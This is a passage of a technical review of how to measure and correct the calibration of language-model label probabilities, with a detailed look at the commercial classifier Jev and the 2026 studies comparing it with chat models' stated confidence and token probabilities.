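```

Suppose "whirlpool bath" has a probability of 0.002 after the question and 0.00001 after "the answer is:", while "puddle" has 0.004 and 0.0001. Dividing the first probability by the second gives scores of 200 and 40, so the rare but fitting phrase ranks first. For the largest GPT-3 model, this scoring raised accuracy on CommonsenseQA from 61.0% to 66.7% but lowered it from 57.6% to 53.5% on HellaSwag, a test of choosing how a text continues. The scores can exceed 1, so they are not probabilities and cannot be checked for calibration.

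*Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues, 2023) shows when competing wordings can change an answer. If the two best options have probabilities of 0.55 and 0.35, the other 0.10 can't change the choice, even if all of it belongs to the second option. With lettered options and one solved example in the prompt, the options' total probability came close to 1 for all six models. Accuracy didn't always rise with that total, and two of the older base models did best when the prompt left the options out. Holtzman and colleagues' correction generally lowered the accuracy of the strongest models, so it has little use in a modern classifier whose prompt lists the labels.

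However, a model may not use the options even when the prompt lists them. In *Scoring the Wrong Question*, Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave models an exam question that ended with an instruction to answer A, B, C or D. The prompt then asked how many of 100 readers would get it right, with 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90 as the options. Three Qwen3 models usually began by answering the exam question. In one test, the median total probability of the five numbers was about 10⁻¹⁵, but dividing each number's probability by the total still produced an ordinary-looking set of probabilities.

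The resulting forecasts were no better than chance, with an average AUROC of 0.493. Starting the model's reply with "Out of 100 such readers, about" raised it to 0.615. Adding up the labels' probabilities before normalising would have revealed the problem, and this check needs no labelled data. However, scores can still be useful when the total is low. In another test, "True" and "False" together had a median probability below one in ten million, but their normalised scores ranked trivia answers well, with an AUROC of 0.860.

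### Preferences for particular labels and letters

Label scores can also be wrong because a model favours some labels regardless of the text. In *Calibrate Before Use*, Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021) found that GPT-3 favoured labels that were frequent among the solved examples in its prompt, labels near the end of the prompt, and words common in ordinary text. On a set of encyclopedia entries with 14 equally frequent topics, it predicted "book" 11 times as often as "artist". With one set of four film reviews as examples, changing only their order raised accuracy from 54.3% to 93.4%.

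Zhao and colleagues proposed contextual calibration, the correction that Liu and colleagues later tried on guards using a blank message instead of "N/A". With one prompt, GPT-3 gave "N/A" a 61.8% probability of being positive, so the correction lowers a review's positive score from 0.60 to 0.48 and changes its label to negative. The method raised accuracy by up to 30 percentage points. Zhao and colleagues note that its goal is different from matching confidence to accuracy.

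"N/A" isn't always a neutral input. *Batch Calibration* (2023) points out that if the task is to decide whether a sentence answers a question, and both are "N/A", the model may treat them as a match. *Mitigating Label Biases for In-context Learning* (2023) uses random words from the task's own texts instead. *Batch Calibration* averages the scores of real texts, but if 95% of a website's posts really are harmless, evening out the average removes that imbalance along with the bias.

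Bhatt and Ivanova (2026), in *RBCorr*, avoid this by using about 100 labelled texts, with the same number for each label. They subtract each label's average log-probability on these texts from its log-probability on new ones. For the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, the correction raised accuracy on yes-or-no reading questions from 59.0% to 87.9%. On four-option exam questions, where the model had little bias to remove, the correction changed accuracy by less than one point, while contextual calibration lowered it by 9.5 to 14.0 points.

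Only about 10% of the corrections kept most of their benefit with another model or another prompt format, and about 22% did with another dataset. Bhatt and Ivanova measured accuracy and bias rather than calibration, so it may still be necessary to fit a temperature after the correction.

Word frequency doesn't fully explain why models are biased toward some labels. *Label Collapse in Diffusion Language Model In-Context Learning* (2026) studied models that fill in a text in several passes instead of writing it from left to right. When one label word was at least 2.5 times as common as the other, the model was biased toward the more common one in only 7 of 14 cases.

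Replacing the labels with letters avoids splitting probability between different wordings of the same label, but in Cook and Song's tests it lowered average accuracy by 3 to 6 percentage points and raised the ECE from about 0.22 to about 0.25. The AUROC hardly changed.

Cook and Song also compared label scores with stated confidence, which Badhe and colleagues did not. When the models gave a label followed by one of five confidence phrases, the average ECE was 0.150, better than the 0.223 for ordinary label scores. But the label scores ranked answers much better, with an AUROC of 0.764 against 0.636. This matches the pattern in Hu's moderation tests and extends it to tasks with up to 151 labels.

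### A calibrator trained across tasks

A correction usually has to be refitted for each task and model. Dhar and colleagues try to avoid this with CalibFormer, a small neural network trained once, on ten labelled datasets (including GoEmotions) and three language models. It can correct other models on other tasks without further training. The only labelled data it needs are the solved examples already in the prompt.

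CalibFormer uses those examples to test the language model. The model processes them in order, so its label scores for each example are computed before the correct label appears and can be checked against it. At each step, CalibFormer receives the model's two highest label scores, along with whether the model's previous prediction was right and how much probability it gave to the correct label. From this record, CalibFormer estimates the probability that the model's label for the new text is right. It then finds the temperature that makes the top label's score equal to this estimate.

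Dhar and colleagues tested four language models and eight tasks that were not in the training data. For comparison, they fitted a temperature to the examples in each prompt. The table gives the better of two versions.

| Average ECE, randomly chosen examples | Uncorrected | Temperature | CalibFormer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-mini | 0.257 | 0.091 | 0.072 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.102 | 0.073 | 0.049 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 0.209 | 0.075 | 0.055 |
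| Gemini 2.5 Flash (four tasks) | 0.122 | 0.067 | 0.045 |

The temperature alone provides between 55% and 90% of the improvement, so a user can get most of the benefit without installing a second model. A method related to contextual calibration worsened Phi-4-mini's calibration, raising its ECE to 0.278. CalibFormer can also slightly worsen calibration where a model is already well calibrated. On one set of Amazon reviews, it raised the ECE of Qwen3.5-9B from 0.049 to 0.054.

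For labels with several tokens, Dhar and colleagues use a prefix tree. At each branch, they discard the tokens that cannot continue a label and rescale the rest to sum to 1. For example, the labels might be "card_arrived", "card_declined", "card_in_transit" and "cash_transferred". If the model gives "card" 0.4 and "cash" 0.1, these become 0.8 and 0.2. If it then gives "_arrived" 0.05, "_declined" 0.02 and "_in" 0.03 after "card", these become 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3. Only "_transit" can follow "card_in", so its probability becomes 1, and "card_in_transit" gets 0.8 × 0.3 × 1 = 0.24. The most likely label is "card_arrived", with 0.40, and "cash_transferred" gets 0.20.

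Normalising only at the end can give a different answer from the tree. If "_transferred" has a probability of 0.9 after "cash", the full product for "cash_transferred" is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09, well above the 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.02 for "card_arrived". The tree does not account for how unlikely all the card labels were after "card". In practice such conflicts seem to matter little, since Cook and Song found almost identical averages for the two methods, with an ECE of 0.223 for both.

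### Correcting ordered labels from 20 examples

When labels have an order, such as one to five stars, a model's errors often lean in one direction, and adjusting the temperature can't correct that. In *CORDIAL*, Wang, Wang and Halgamuge (2026) used four open chat models to rate three kinds of Amazon products from reviews and to rate the sentiment of video transcripts on seven levels. The highest label score averaged 0.92 to 0.96, depending on the dataset. But the main model, Qwen2.5-7B, was right on only 66% to 75% of the reviews and 32% of the transcripts. It tended to give reviews too few stars and to judge transcripts as more extreme than people did.

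Their method, CORDIAL, treats the model's rating as a noisy measurement of the true one. In one of its two forms, the corrected probability of rating z is

```
p(z) = r × sum over y of q(y) × G(z, s × y + d) + (1 − r) × share(z)
G(z, c) is proportional to exp(−k × (z − c)²)
```

Here q(y) is the model's score for rating y after temperature scaling, and share(z) is how common rating z is among the labelled examples. The correction has four numbers to fit besides the temperature. The offset d moves ratings up or down, s stretches or compresses the scale, k sets how tightly the probabilities cluster, and r sets how much to trust the model.

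Suppose the model gives four stars a probability of 1, but its ratings are typically half a star too low. With d = 0.5 and the other three numbers set to 1, four and five stars each get 0.47 and three stars gets 0.06. Temperature scaling could not make this correction, because it can only spread probability according to the model's own scores for the other ratings.

CORDIAL averages over many plausible values of the five numbers instead of relying on a single fit. It then combines the result with temperature scaling and two other standard corrections. The table shows log loss for Qwen2.5-7B.

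| Log loss | Uncorrected | Temperature, 20 labels | CORDIAL, 20 labels | CORDIAL, 200 labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Music reviews | 1.339 | 0.693 | 0.473 | 0.420 |
| Beauty reviews | 2.052 | 0.766 | 0.596 | 0.541 |
| Software reviews | 2.093 | 0.792 | 0.718 | 0.663 |
| Video transcripts | 5.806 | 1.682 | 1.330 | 1.172 |

Assigning every rating the same probability gives a log loss of 1.61 with five levels and 1.95 with seven, so the uncorrected scores were worse than a uniform guess on three of the four datasets. Across all four models and with 5 to 100 labelled examples, CORDIAL had the lowest log loss of nine methods in 76 of 80 settings. The study doesn't report ECE or test stated ratings or confidences.

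The advantage comes from having few numbers to fit, so it disappears as labels accumulate. Dirichlet calibration, which fits 30 numbers for five ratings and 56 for seven, became clearly better with between 500 and 2,000 labelled examples. Even at 2,000, its log loss was lower by at most 0.042.

The researchers also tried putting the 20 to 100 labelled examples into the prompt instead of fitting a correction to them. Accuracy was similar, but the log loss was 2.3 to 3.3 times as high as with CORDIAL.

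## Jev, a commercial classifier sold on calibrated probabilities

Most of the classifiers discussed so far needed a correction on labelled examples before anyone could use their scores as probabilities. The startup TypeSafe sells a model, Jev, whose probabilities it describes as already calibrated. TypeSafe released Jev in September 2026, and within weeks researchers had compared it with human labels and with the stated confidence of chat models.

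### What a user sends and receives

Jev is a typed decision model, which means it answers questions with probabilities over fixed answers and returns no free text. Each request contains a text and one or more questions. *JEV versus LLMs* (Denney and DiGiuseppe, 2026) describes three types of question. A Choice question has named options, such as billing, technical and account. A Noul question has the answers yes and no, and could ask whether a customer was charged twice. A Score question has two to ten levels, each described in words, and could ask how urgent a message is. For a Score question, Jev returns the probability of each level and their weighted average.

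For the message from the customer who was charged twice and can't log in, Jev might return 0.71 for billing, 0.26 for account and 0.03 for technical. It therefore works as a label-restricted classifier, though TypeSafe hasn't disclosed whether it computes these probabilities from logits. Jev gives them to two decimals. A Choice answer also includes a confidence value, but Denney and DiGiuseppe found that it was almost exactly a rescaling of the chosen option's probability, with a correlation of 0.9997.

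### The company's case

*Introducing System One Models and Jev* (Almeida, 2026) presents Jev as a component for automation. Diogo Almeida, TypeSafe's founder, previously worked at OpenAI on the research behind ChatGPT. Almeida argues that a model that does a task correctly 95% of the time still can't automate it if nobody can tell which answers are wrong. Almeida says chat models state confidence that is too high and inconsistent, while Jev gives a calibrated probability with every answer. Jev responds in 70 to 500 milliseconds and costs $0.042 per million input tokens.

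Jev is guaranteed never to return an answer outside the list, but it can still choose the wrong queue, so Almeida's claim that it "*can't* hallucinate" is weaker than it sounds. The post also explains "calibrated" as "higher confidence means higher accuracy", which describes good ranking, not calibration.

TypeSafe doesn't publish results on public benchmarks. *Typed Decision Models* (Tang and Zheng, 2026), an audit of the early research, reports that the company instead compares Jev with the average answer of two leading language models on sample workflows. This is a sensible test for a company that already uses such a model and wants a cheaper one that behaves the same way. The test can't show how often Jev is right, because the larger models' mistakes are counted as correct answers.

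The same problem affects calibration. Suppose Jev gives billing a probability of 0.90 for each of 100 messages, and the larger models choose billing for 90 of them. Jev looks perfectly calibrated. But if the support staff find that the larger models were wrong about ten of those 90 and right about all the other messages, only 80 of the 100 belonged to billing and Jev was overconfident. Jev can also look worse calibrated than it is, because it is marked wrong whenever it is right and the larger models are wrong.

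TypeSafe also offers software that runs the same questions on other language models. The software asks these models to state probabilities and does not read their token probabilities, so a comparison made with it leaves out label scores, the closest alternative to Jev's own output.

### What TypeSafe has disclosed about the training

TypeSafe calls its training method Reinforcement Learning for Calibrated Decisions (RLCD). Almeida contrasts it with training on human preferences and on verifiable rewards, and describes its goal as "epistemically honest probabilities". The company has not published the reward, the training data or the model's architecture, so outsiders cannot check how the method works or how much it contributes to Jev's results.

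Outside developers have tried to reconstruct the method from this description. One of them, Anthony Maio, trained a small Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion parameters. Ibrahim and Zaki (2026), in *Evaluating Decision Models for Text Annotation in Computational Social Science*, describe the reward as

```
reward = outcome − probability of the chosen option
```

where the outcome is 1 if the choice is right and 0 if it is wrong. Suppose billing is the right queue for 70% of messages of a certain kind. If the model gives billing 0.9, choosing it earns −0.2 on average, so training makes billing less probable. If the model gives it 0.5, choosing it earns 0.2 on average, and training makes billing more probable. The average reward is zero at 0.7, the correct probability. If the model picks options at random according to its own probabilities, and training treats each reward as a fixed number, the average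 update is in the direction that lowers the Brier score summed over all options.

This is Maio's guess at the method, and TypeSafe may do something quite different. The training also had only a small effect on calibration. In Ibrahim and Zaki's tests, the median ECE was 0.128 for the trained model and 0.144 for the same model without the training.

Similar results may not require a special kind of model. Tang and Zheng cite a study of scam phone calls that trained two versions of Qwen3-4B, one as a typed decision model and one to write its answer as text. After temperature scaling, the typed model's probabilities and the text model's label probabilities both had an ECE of 0.050. The typed model ranked the calls slightly better, with an AUROC of 0.972 against 0.950.

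### Police reports of car crashes

*Calibrated Decisions at Scale* (Rafe and Das, 2026) is the most thorough test of Jev's calibration against human labels. Police officers in Texas write a short account of each crash, which often mentions things the official form leaves out, such as a driver falling asleep. Rafe and Das gave Jev 195,857 of these accounts and asked 27 questions about each, at a total cost of $30.22. Sixteen of the questions were yes-or-no, such as whether the account mentions alcohol, a phone or a wild animal.

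To check the yes-or-no answers, three people with graduate training in transport safety labelled 400 of the accounts. They had the same definitions as Jev but didn't see its answers, and they labelled what the account stated, not what had probably happened. At least two people judged each pair of account and question. After Rafe and Das dropped the unclear or disputed pairs, 2,416 remained. Since most of Jev's probabilities are close to 0, Rafe and Das included more accounts with mid-range probabilities, then weighted the results to match a random sample of 150,000.

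Jev's probabilities of "yes" were too high on average, with a mean of 4.8% compared with a true share of 2.7%. The pooled ECE was 0.0231. It compares the probability of "yes" with the share of "yes" labels, whereas most of the ECEs above concern the chosen answer.

Rafe and Das also fitted a line to the log-odds:

```
log-odds of "yes" in the labels = −0.82 + 1.63 × log-odds of Jev's probability
```

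A calibrated classifier would have a slope of 1 and an intercept of 0. Jev's slope of 1.63 means that its probabilities were too cautious, or not close enough to 0 and 1. By this formula, the answer is "yes" 94% of the time when Jev gives 0.90, and only 0.4% of the time when it gives 0.05. Nearly all of Jev's probabilities are at the low end, so this caution makes their average too high. The negative intercept means that probabilities in the middle are also too high. When Jev gives 0.50, the answer is "yes" about 31% of the time.

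Platt scaling fits these two numbers. Rafe and Das fitted it on half of the accounts and tested it on the other half, over 50 random splits. The ECE fell from 0.0231 to 0.0069, and isotonic regression did equally well. The correction takes little work, since each person's share of the labelling would take about 3.4 hours at the typical speed. When each question got its own correction, the ECE fell for 10 of the 11 questions that had enough "yes" labels. For the other question, about vehicle defects, it rose from 0.0324 to 0.0339.

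Rafe and Das also compared Jev's answers to nine of the questions with the official database. Jev's apparent accuracy depended heavily on which reference was used. On drug involvement, its agreement (Cohen's kappa) was 0.48 with the database and 0.96 with the human labels. Officers often mention drugs in the account without recording them on the form. For most questions, the ECE was about the same with either reference.

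### Why rare events make the error look small

An ECE of 0.0231, which would be excellent on most of the tests in earlier sections, is less impressive here because the right answer is "yes" only 2.7% of the time. A classifier that gave "yes" a probability of 0 on every question would have an ECE of 0.027 and would not find any of the crashes that involved alcohol.

Always giving a probability of 0.027 would yield a Brier score of about 0.026. Jev's score was 0.0045, so its probabilities were very informative despite the overestimate.

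For very rare events, a classifier can have a tiny ECE and still have a large relative error. Jev's lowest probability in practice is 0.01, since it never returned 0 in 2.4 million answers. If one account in 1,000 mentions a pregnancy, the average probability will be at least ten times too high, but the ECE could be as low as 0.009. In the Texas data, Jev gave pregnancy a probability above 0.5 in 0.116% of the accounts, but its average probability was 1.179%, mostly from accounts at 0.01. Adding up the probabilities to count crashes whose accounts mention a pregnancy would give a result about ten times too high.

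Pooling several tasks can hide errors in the same way as wide bins, because probabilities that are too high on one task can cancel out those that are too low on another. Tang and Zheng report an example in which Jev was used to detect signs of misbehaviour by AI systems. The pooled ECE was 0.047, but the median ECE across the separate benchmarks was 0.168.

### The same crash reports with two chat models

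Rafe and Das also asked Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-5.6 Sol to state probabilities for the 400 labelled accounts. This is one of the few tests that compares Jev with the stated confidence of chat models on the same items. F1 in this table combines the share of "yes" answers that were right with the share of true cases found, and its best value is 1.

| 2,416 judgments | F1 | ECE | Brier score | Slope |
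|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | 0.908 | 0.0231 | 0.0045 | 1.63 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.967 | 0.0282 | 0.0025 | 2.55 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.885 | 0.0027 | 0.0056 | 0.98 |

Sol had by far the lowest ECE but the highest (worst) Brier score, while Fable had the highest ECE and the lowest Brier score. Sol's probabilities were right on average, which makes them the best of the three for estimating how common something is. But Sol missed 19% of the true cases, so Fable's probabilities were closer to the truth for individual reports. Fable's probabilities were even more cautious than Jev's, with a slope of 2.55.

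The correction lowered Jev's Brier score to 0.0036, which is still worse than Fable's uncorrected 0.0025, and Fable's high slope suggests that a correction would help Fable too. The chat models had an advantage because they could reason before answering and so used more computation per question.

### Nineteen chat models on social science labels

Ibrahim and Zaki ran the largest comparison of this kind. They chose 18 classification tasks from social science, such as identifying the stance of a tweet or the politeness of a request. They used three as a pilot and compared Jev with 19 language models on the other 15. For the language models, they used the prompts of an earlier benchmark and added one line to request a confidence from 0 to 100. They gave Jev the same instructions and definitions in the form of a Choice question.

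Ibrahim and Zaki predicted in a plan registered before the main test that Jev would have a lower median ECE than every language model. Its median ECE was lower than that of 16 models but higher than that of three Claude models. The table shows medians over the 15 tasks for a selection of models.

| | ECE | Share of answers with confidence of at least 0.9 | Accuracy of those answers |
|---|---|---|---|
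| Claude Opus 5 | 0.066 | 0.259 | 0.862 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.073 | 0.192 | 0.953 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.075 | 0.095 | 0.942 |
| Jev | 0.157 | 0.376 | 0.815 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.167 | 0.191 | 0.852 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.189 | 0.742 | 0.797 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.233 | 0.763 | 0.738 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.333 | 0.862 | 0.637 |

Jev was overconfident on these tasks, whereas it had been underconfident on the crash reports. When it gave a confidence of at least 0.9, it was right 81.5% of the time on the median task. Sol, which had the lowest ECE on the crash reports, did worse than Jev here, and Fable did much better than Jev.

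The three Claude models' lead over Jev is somewhat uncertain. The 95% intervals for the medians of Jev (0.108 to 0.233) and Opus 5 (0.046 to 0.137) overlap. With bins that hold equal numbers of answers, Sonnet 5 falls slightly behind Jev, though Opus 5 stays ahead. The study also reports Brier scores, but they can't resolve this uncertainty. Jev's scores exceed 1 on some tasks, which is impossible for the squared error of a single confidence, so they appear to sum over all the labels while those of the language models cover only the chosen answer.

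Correcting the cheaper language models' probabilities may remove Jev's advantage over them. After Ibrahim and Zaki fitted a single temperature on the three pilot tasks, several of these models moved ahead of Jev on the other 15.

The medians don't show how much results differ between tasks. Jev did worst at rating the empathy of replies in an online support forum. It had a confidence of at least 0.9 in 78% of its ratings and was right on 38% of those, hardly better than its 37% on the whole task. The best chat models failed in the same way. Opus 5 was right 39% of the time with an ECE of 0.514, and Fable 5.1 was right 38% of the time with an ECE of 0.518, close to Jev's 0.538. Ibrahim and Zaki present the result as a failure of Jev's confidence, but the labels may follow rules that the prompt doesn't explain and that no model could guess from the text.

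Jev did best at recognising features of Indian English, where it was right 71% of the time and had an ECE of 0.063. Opus 5 was right 45% of the time and had an ECE of 0.272. The researchers had expected Jev's calibration to be unusually poor on this task.

### Other comparisons on the same items

*To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) tested a later version, Jev 1.14, as a judge that picks the better of two answers. Its ECE was 0.019, compared with 0.056 for the stated confidence of Claude Haiku, 0.075 for GPT-5.6 without reasoning and 0.087 for Claude Opus. This is Jev's clearest advantage over stated confidence, although pooling several benchmarks could hide errors that cancel out. Clef, another typed decision model, had an ECE of 0.132, so models of this type are not always this well calibrated.

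On phishing emails, *JEV vs. LLMs* (2026) reports an ECE of 0.159 for Jev, 0.162 for Nemotron 3 Ultra, 0.183 for Gemini and 0.218 for Llama 4 Maverick. The difference between Jev and Nemotron is too small to mean much, as the paper notes. An ECE of 0.159 would be too high for a company that wanted to delete suspicious emails automatically.

Denney and DiGiuseppe compared Jev mainly with token probabilities. They repeated seven published political science studies with Jev, GPT-6 Luna and the open model Qwen3.8-27B, using human labels as the reference wherever they measured calibration. On all eight text classification tasks, Jev had a lower ECE than Luna when they asked each question once. Luna's probabilities were often extreme. When the models had to decide which of two political parties was further right, 74% of Luna's probabilities were below 0.01 or above 0.99, compared with 18% of Jev's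 and 16% of Qwen's.

Qwen had a lower ECE than Jev on the four tasks that compared two texts, but a higher one on three of the four labelling tasks. An ordinary open model can therefore match Jev's calibration on some tasks without having its probabilities corrected.

In one task in the study, Luna and Qwen did state their probabilities in the reply. The models sorted 37,709 terrorist incidents into nine types of attack. On this task, Jev's ECE was higher than Luna's and lower than Qwen's. Luna also ranked its answers better than Jev did, but only when the prompt included definitions of the categories.

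*Reading Right, Acting Wrong* (2026), a test of decisions made by AI agents, compared Jev's probabilities with those read from a Gemma model. Jev's ECE was 0.068 and Gemma's was 0.191. Gemma had an average confidence of 0.98 but was right 79% of the time. Geuter and colleagues found the same overconfidence in Gemma models and corrected it with temperature scaling. The study left GPT-6.1 out of this comparison because its probabilities were stated rather than read from the model.

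Only four of these studies clearly compare Jev with stated confidence on the same items, and their results disagree. Jev had the lower ECE for judging pairs of answers, while Luna had the lower ECE for classifying types of attack. The other two studies found some chat models better than Jev and some worse. None of them used the same labelled examples to correct both Jev's probabilities and a chat model's stated confidence before comparing them.

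### Calibration in the early audit

Tang and Zheng reviewed 28 papers on typed decision models that appeared between 19 and 24 September 2026, 22 of which tested Jev. Among the papers that relied on the probabilities or described them as calibrated, 17 gave enough detail to judge whether they had measured calibration, and 13 of those had. Of the 27 papers that evaluated a model, 21 did not compare it with label probabilities from an ordinary language model. Most of the results therefore cannot show whether an advantage comes from Jev's training or from reading probabilities instead of generated text.

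According to the audit, Jev's probabilities often rank answers usefully, but their calibration varies from one use to another. When Jev graded answers against detailed criteria on multi-level scales, its confidence was only weakly related to whether the grade was right, with AUROCs of 0.57 to 0.70 on most sets and no better than chance on one. In a test where Jev chose which software tool an agent should use, its wrong choices had an average confidence of 0.778.

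Jev can be very reliable on easier tasks when its confidence is close to 1. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) tested it on MASSIVE, a collection of commands for voice assistants. Among 862 English commands where its confidence was 0.97 or more, it made 5 errors, an accuracy of 99.4%. A reading of 1.00 means a probability of at least 0.995, because of rounding to two decimals.

Jev 1.14 was also well calibrated on decisions about images in *OmniDecisionBench* (2026), with an average ECE of 0.045. A low ECE does not guarantee that its probabilities stay consistent when the wording, language or data changes.

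### Accuracy

Jev is well calibrated but less accurate than the best language models. In Ibrahim and Zaki's study, the best language model for each task outscored Jev on 14 of the 15 tasks, with a median gap of 11.6 points of macro-F1. Tang and Zheng list gaps of 5.8 percentage points on a contract-reading test and 14.6 points on JudgeBench, a test of judging difficult answers. Several studies that found Jev equal to larger models used tests on which nearly every model scored close to 100%.

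Jev's low price can still make it useful as a first step. Ibrahim and Zaki kept Jev's answer whenever its confidence was at least 0.8 and sent the remaining inputs to Gemini 3.8 Flash. This combination cost 56% as much as using Gemini alone, with a median accuracy of 0.674 compared with Gemini's 0.678.

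## Whether Jev's probabilities are consistent and carry over to new data

Jev was too cautious on the Texas crash reports and overconfident on the social science tasks. *Jev can't be calibrated* (Molas, 2026) gives a reason to expect such differences. Calibration depends on the user's data as well as on the model, and Jev gives the same probability for the same input whoever sends it.

### The same score at two companies

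Suppose a company receives 1,000 messages, of which 500 are spam. A filter gives a score of 0.7 to 70 of the spam messages and 30 of the others. Of these 100 messages, 70% are spam, so the score is right.

Another company also receives 1,000 messages, but only 100 are spam. If spam looks the same at both companies, and so do the other messages, the filter gives 0.7 to the same shares of each, 14% of the spam and 6% of the rest. That makes 14 spam messages and 54 others, so only 14 of 68, or 21%, are spam. The same result follows from the odds, which are the probability of spam divided by the probability of no spam:

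```
new odds = old odds × (new overall odds of spam / old overall odds of spam)
         = 7/3 × (1/9) / 1 = 7/27
```

Odds of 7/27 are a probability of 7/34, or about 0.21.

No single score can be right at both companies. A filter calibrated on their pooled messages would give these messages 0.5, because 84 of the 168 are spam, which is too low for the first company and too high for the second. Jev could still be calibrated for one user, or for a mixture of users, so the title of Molas's post is slightly overstated. The problem also shrinks when scores are extreme. A score of 0.999 that is right at the first company should be 0.991 at the second.

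Base rates also explain why Jev, when used to detect signs of misbehaviour by AI systems, had a much higher ECE on the separate benchmarks than on the pooled data. According to Tang and Zheng, its average probability did not match the share of positive cases in each benchmark.

The argument is not specific to Jev. A chat model that writes "70" for a message will write about the same number for both companies, and a label score will not change either. The argument therefore supports recalibrating but doesn't favor one kind of probability over the other.

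Lowering the share of spam from half to a tenth subtracts about 2.2 from the log-odds of every score. Platt scaling can make this change, but temperature scaling can't. A company that has already recalibrated can also make the adjustment itself when its share of spam changes, as long as spam and legitimate messages each look the same as before. It can't do this with Jev's raw scores, because outsiders don't know which base rate the scores reflect. Molas recommends fitting Platt scaling on a few hundred labelled examples.

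### Stating the base rate in the prompt

A user could also tell the model that about 10% of the messages are spam. The two companies would then send different inputs, and the model could give each the right probability. This only works if the model uses the number correctly. Molas cites an example where Jev did not, giving a fair coin a 0.92 probability of landing heads.

Porcedda (2026), in *Jev thinks "I don't know", but doesn't say it*, tested this ability on 365 examples made from 92 problems. Each prompt states the probability of an event or gives the numbers needed to work it out. Some problems only require Jev to repeat a number, while others require Bayes' rule. Porcedda asked each question ten times and averaged the answers.

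Jev's probabilities differed from the correct ones by an average of 0.082 on yes-or-no questions, 0.114 on Score questions with ten levels of truth, and 0.236 on Choice questions offering "True" and "False". On the Choice questions, Jev tended to give "True" a very high probability whenever the correct one was at least 0.5. An error of 0.082 is still large for a rare event, since it would nearly double a base rate of 0.10.

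Porcedda suggests that Jev has a hidden third answer, "uncertain", which the Choice format leaves out. A correction based on this idea halved the average error of the Choice answers to 0.120. This is weak evidence for a hidden answer, because a flexible curve fitted to the same problems might have done as well. Answers to the yes-or-no question were also more accurate without any correction.

The test did not include probabilities stated by chat models or require Jev to weigh a base rate against the wording of a message, as a spam filter must. It is therefore unknown whether adding a sentence about the base rate would move 0.7 close to 0.21 for either kind of model.

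### Ten questions about the same text

Calibration tests usually include each question in one form. In *Beyond Calibration*, Li, He and Li (2026) asked related questions about the same text and checked whether the answers were consistent with the rules of probability. They used 160 items, each with three possible labels, exactly one of which applies. For 100 items, the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. For the other 60, it is to decide whether passages from medical papers support a "yes", support a "no" or leave the matter open.

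For each label, the researchers asked whether it applied, whether it did not apply, and whether one of the other two applied. A Choice question among all three labels made ten questions per item. If the answers are consistent, they follow these rules:

- The probabilities that a label applies and that it does not apply add up to 1.
- The probabilities of the three labels add up to 1.
- The probability of "A or B" equals the sum of the probabilities of A and B, so it is never below either one.
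- "Not A" and "B or C" get the same probability, because they describe the same event.
- A label gets the same probability from a yes-or-no question as from a Choice question.

They compared Jev with one chat model, Qwen3.8-27B, with its reasoning switched off. For Qwen, they used the probabilities stated in its reply as well as its label scores for "yes" and "no".

| | Jev | Qwen, label score | Qwen, stated |
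|---|---|---|---|
| Average distance from 1 for a label and its negation | 0.064 | 0.293 | 0.122 |
| Pairs more than 0.1 away from 1 | 19.0% | 66.5% | 11.9% |
| "Yes" to both questions, out of 480 pairs | 31 | 4 | 47 |
| "No" to both questions, out of 480 pairs | 1 | 196 | 10 |
| Sum of the three labels, asked separately | 1.14 | 0.71 | 1.03 |

Jev came closest to the negation rule on average. Violations of more than 0.1 were less common in Qwen's stated probabilities than in Jev's, but they were much larger when they occurred. This pattern may be partly because Qwen stated only eight different values, and 70% of its answers were 0.95 or 0.05, which happen to add up to 1, as the rule requires.

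Random variation explains little of Jev's inconsistency. When Denney and DiGiuseppe repeated 1,000 requests, Jev made the same choice in 98.0% of cases, and each option's probability changed by 0.012 on average. Li and colleagues estimate that such variation would put a perfectly consistent model 0.013 away from 1, about a fifth of the distance they measured.

The probabilities followed some of the other rules less closely. Jev's probability for "A or B" differed from the sum of the separate probabilities by 0.138 on average, compared with 0.158 for Qwen's label scores. Jev's yes-or-no and Choice probabilities for the same label differed by 0.091, compared with 0.131 for Qwen.

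Jev's probabilities were more inconsistent when it was uncertain. The average distance from 1 was 0.142 when its probability for the label was between 0.3 and 0.7, and 0.018 when the probability was at most 0.1 or at least 0.9. Qwen's label scores were about equally inconsistent whether they were confident or not.

A comparison with one mid-sized chat model can't show that Jev is more consistent than chat models in general. Li and colleagues cite a study in which GPT-5's probabilities satisfied the negation rule almost perfectly. Some of Jev's inconsistency may also come from sensitivity to wording. Its probabilities for "not A" and "B or C" differed by 0.060, nearly as much as its error on the negation rule.

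### Calibrated answers that contradict each other

A model can be perfectly calibrated on two opposite questions and still give inconsistent probabilities for every message. Suppose half of 100 messages are about billing. For "Is this about billing?", the model gives every message a probability of 0.5, which is calibrated. For "Is this not about billing?", it gives 0.9 to 50 messages, of which 45 are not about billing, and 0.1 to the other 50, of which 5 are not. These probabilities are also calibrated. But the two probabilities for each message should add up to 1, and they add up to 1.4 for half the messages and 0.6 for the other half.

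Calibration allows this because it compares averages over groups of messages, and the two questions group the messages differently. A desk that acts on both answers would treat the same message in incompatible ways.

Conversely, a model that gives every label a probability of 1/3 and every negation 2/3 satisfies all the rules in Li and colleagues' test, but its answers can't be used to tell the items apart.

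Contradictory probabilities prove a calibration error if they are too high or too low on average. Exactly one of the three labels applies to each item, so a third of all statements that a label applies to an item are true. Jev gave these statements an average probability of 0.380, which we can tell is too high without human labels. A test of Jev's Choice answers would miss this error, because Choice probabilities always add up to 1.

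### One choice question or several yes-or-no questions

A user who wants probabilities for three queues can ask Jev one Choice question or three yes-or-no questions. If the yes-or-no answers are 0.80 for billing, 0.50 for account and 0.10 for technical, dividing each by their total of 1.40 gives 0.57, 0.36 and 0.07.

Tang and Zheng report that this method was "much better calibrated" than a Choice question on one workload. The finding comes from *KITE* (2026), in which Hengyu Li used Jev for simulated population experiments. The audit gives no figures for the comparison, and a single workload can't establish a general rule. But Porcedda's results also suggest that the method is better calibrated, as does another experiment that Molas mentions.

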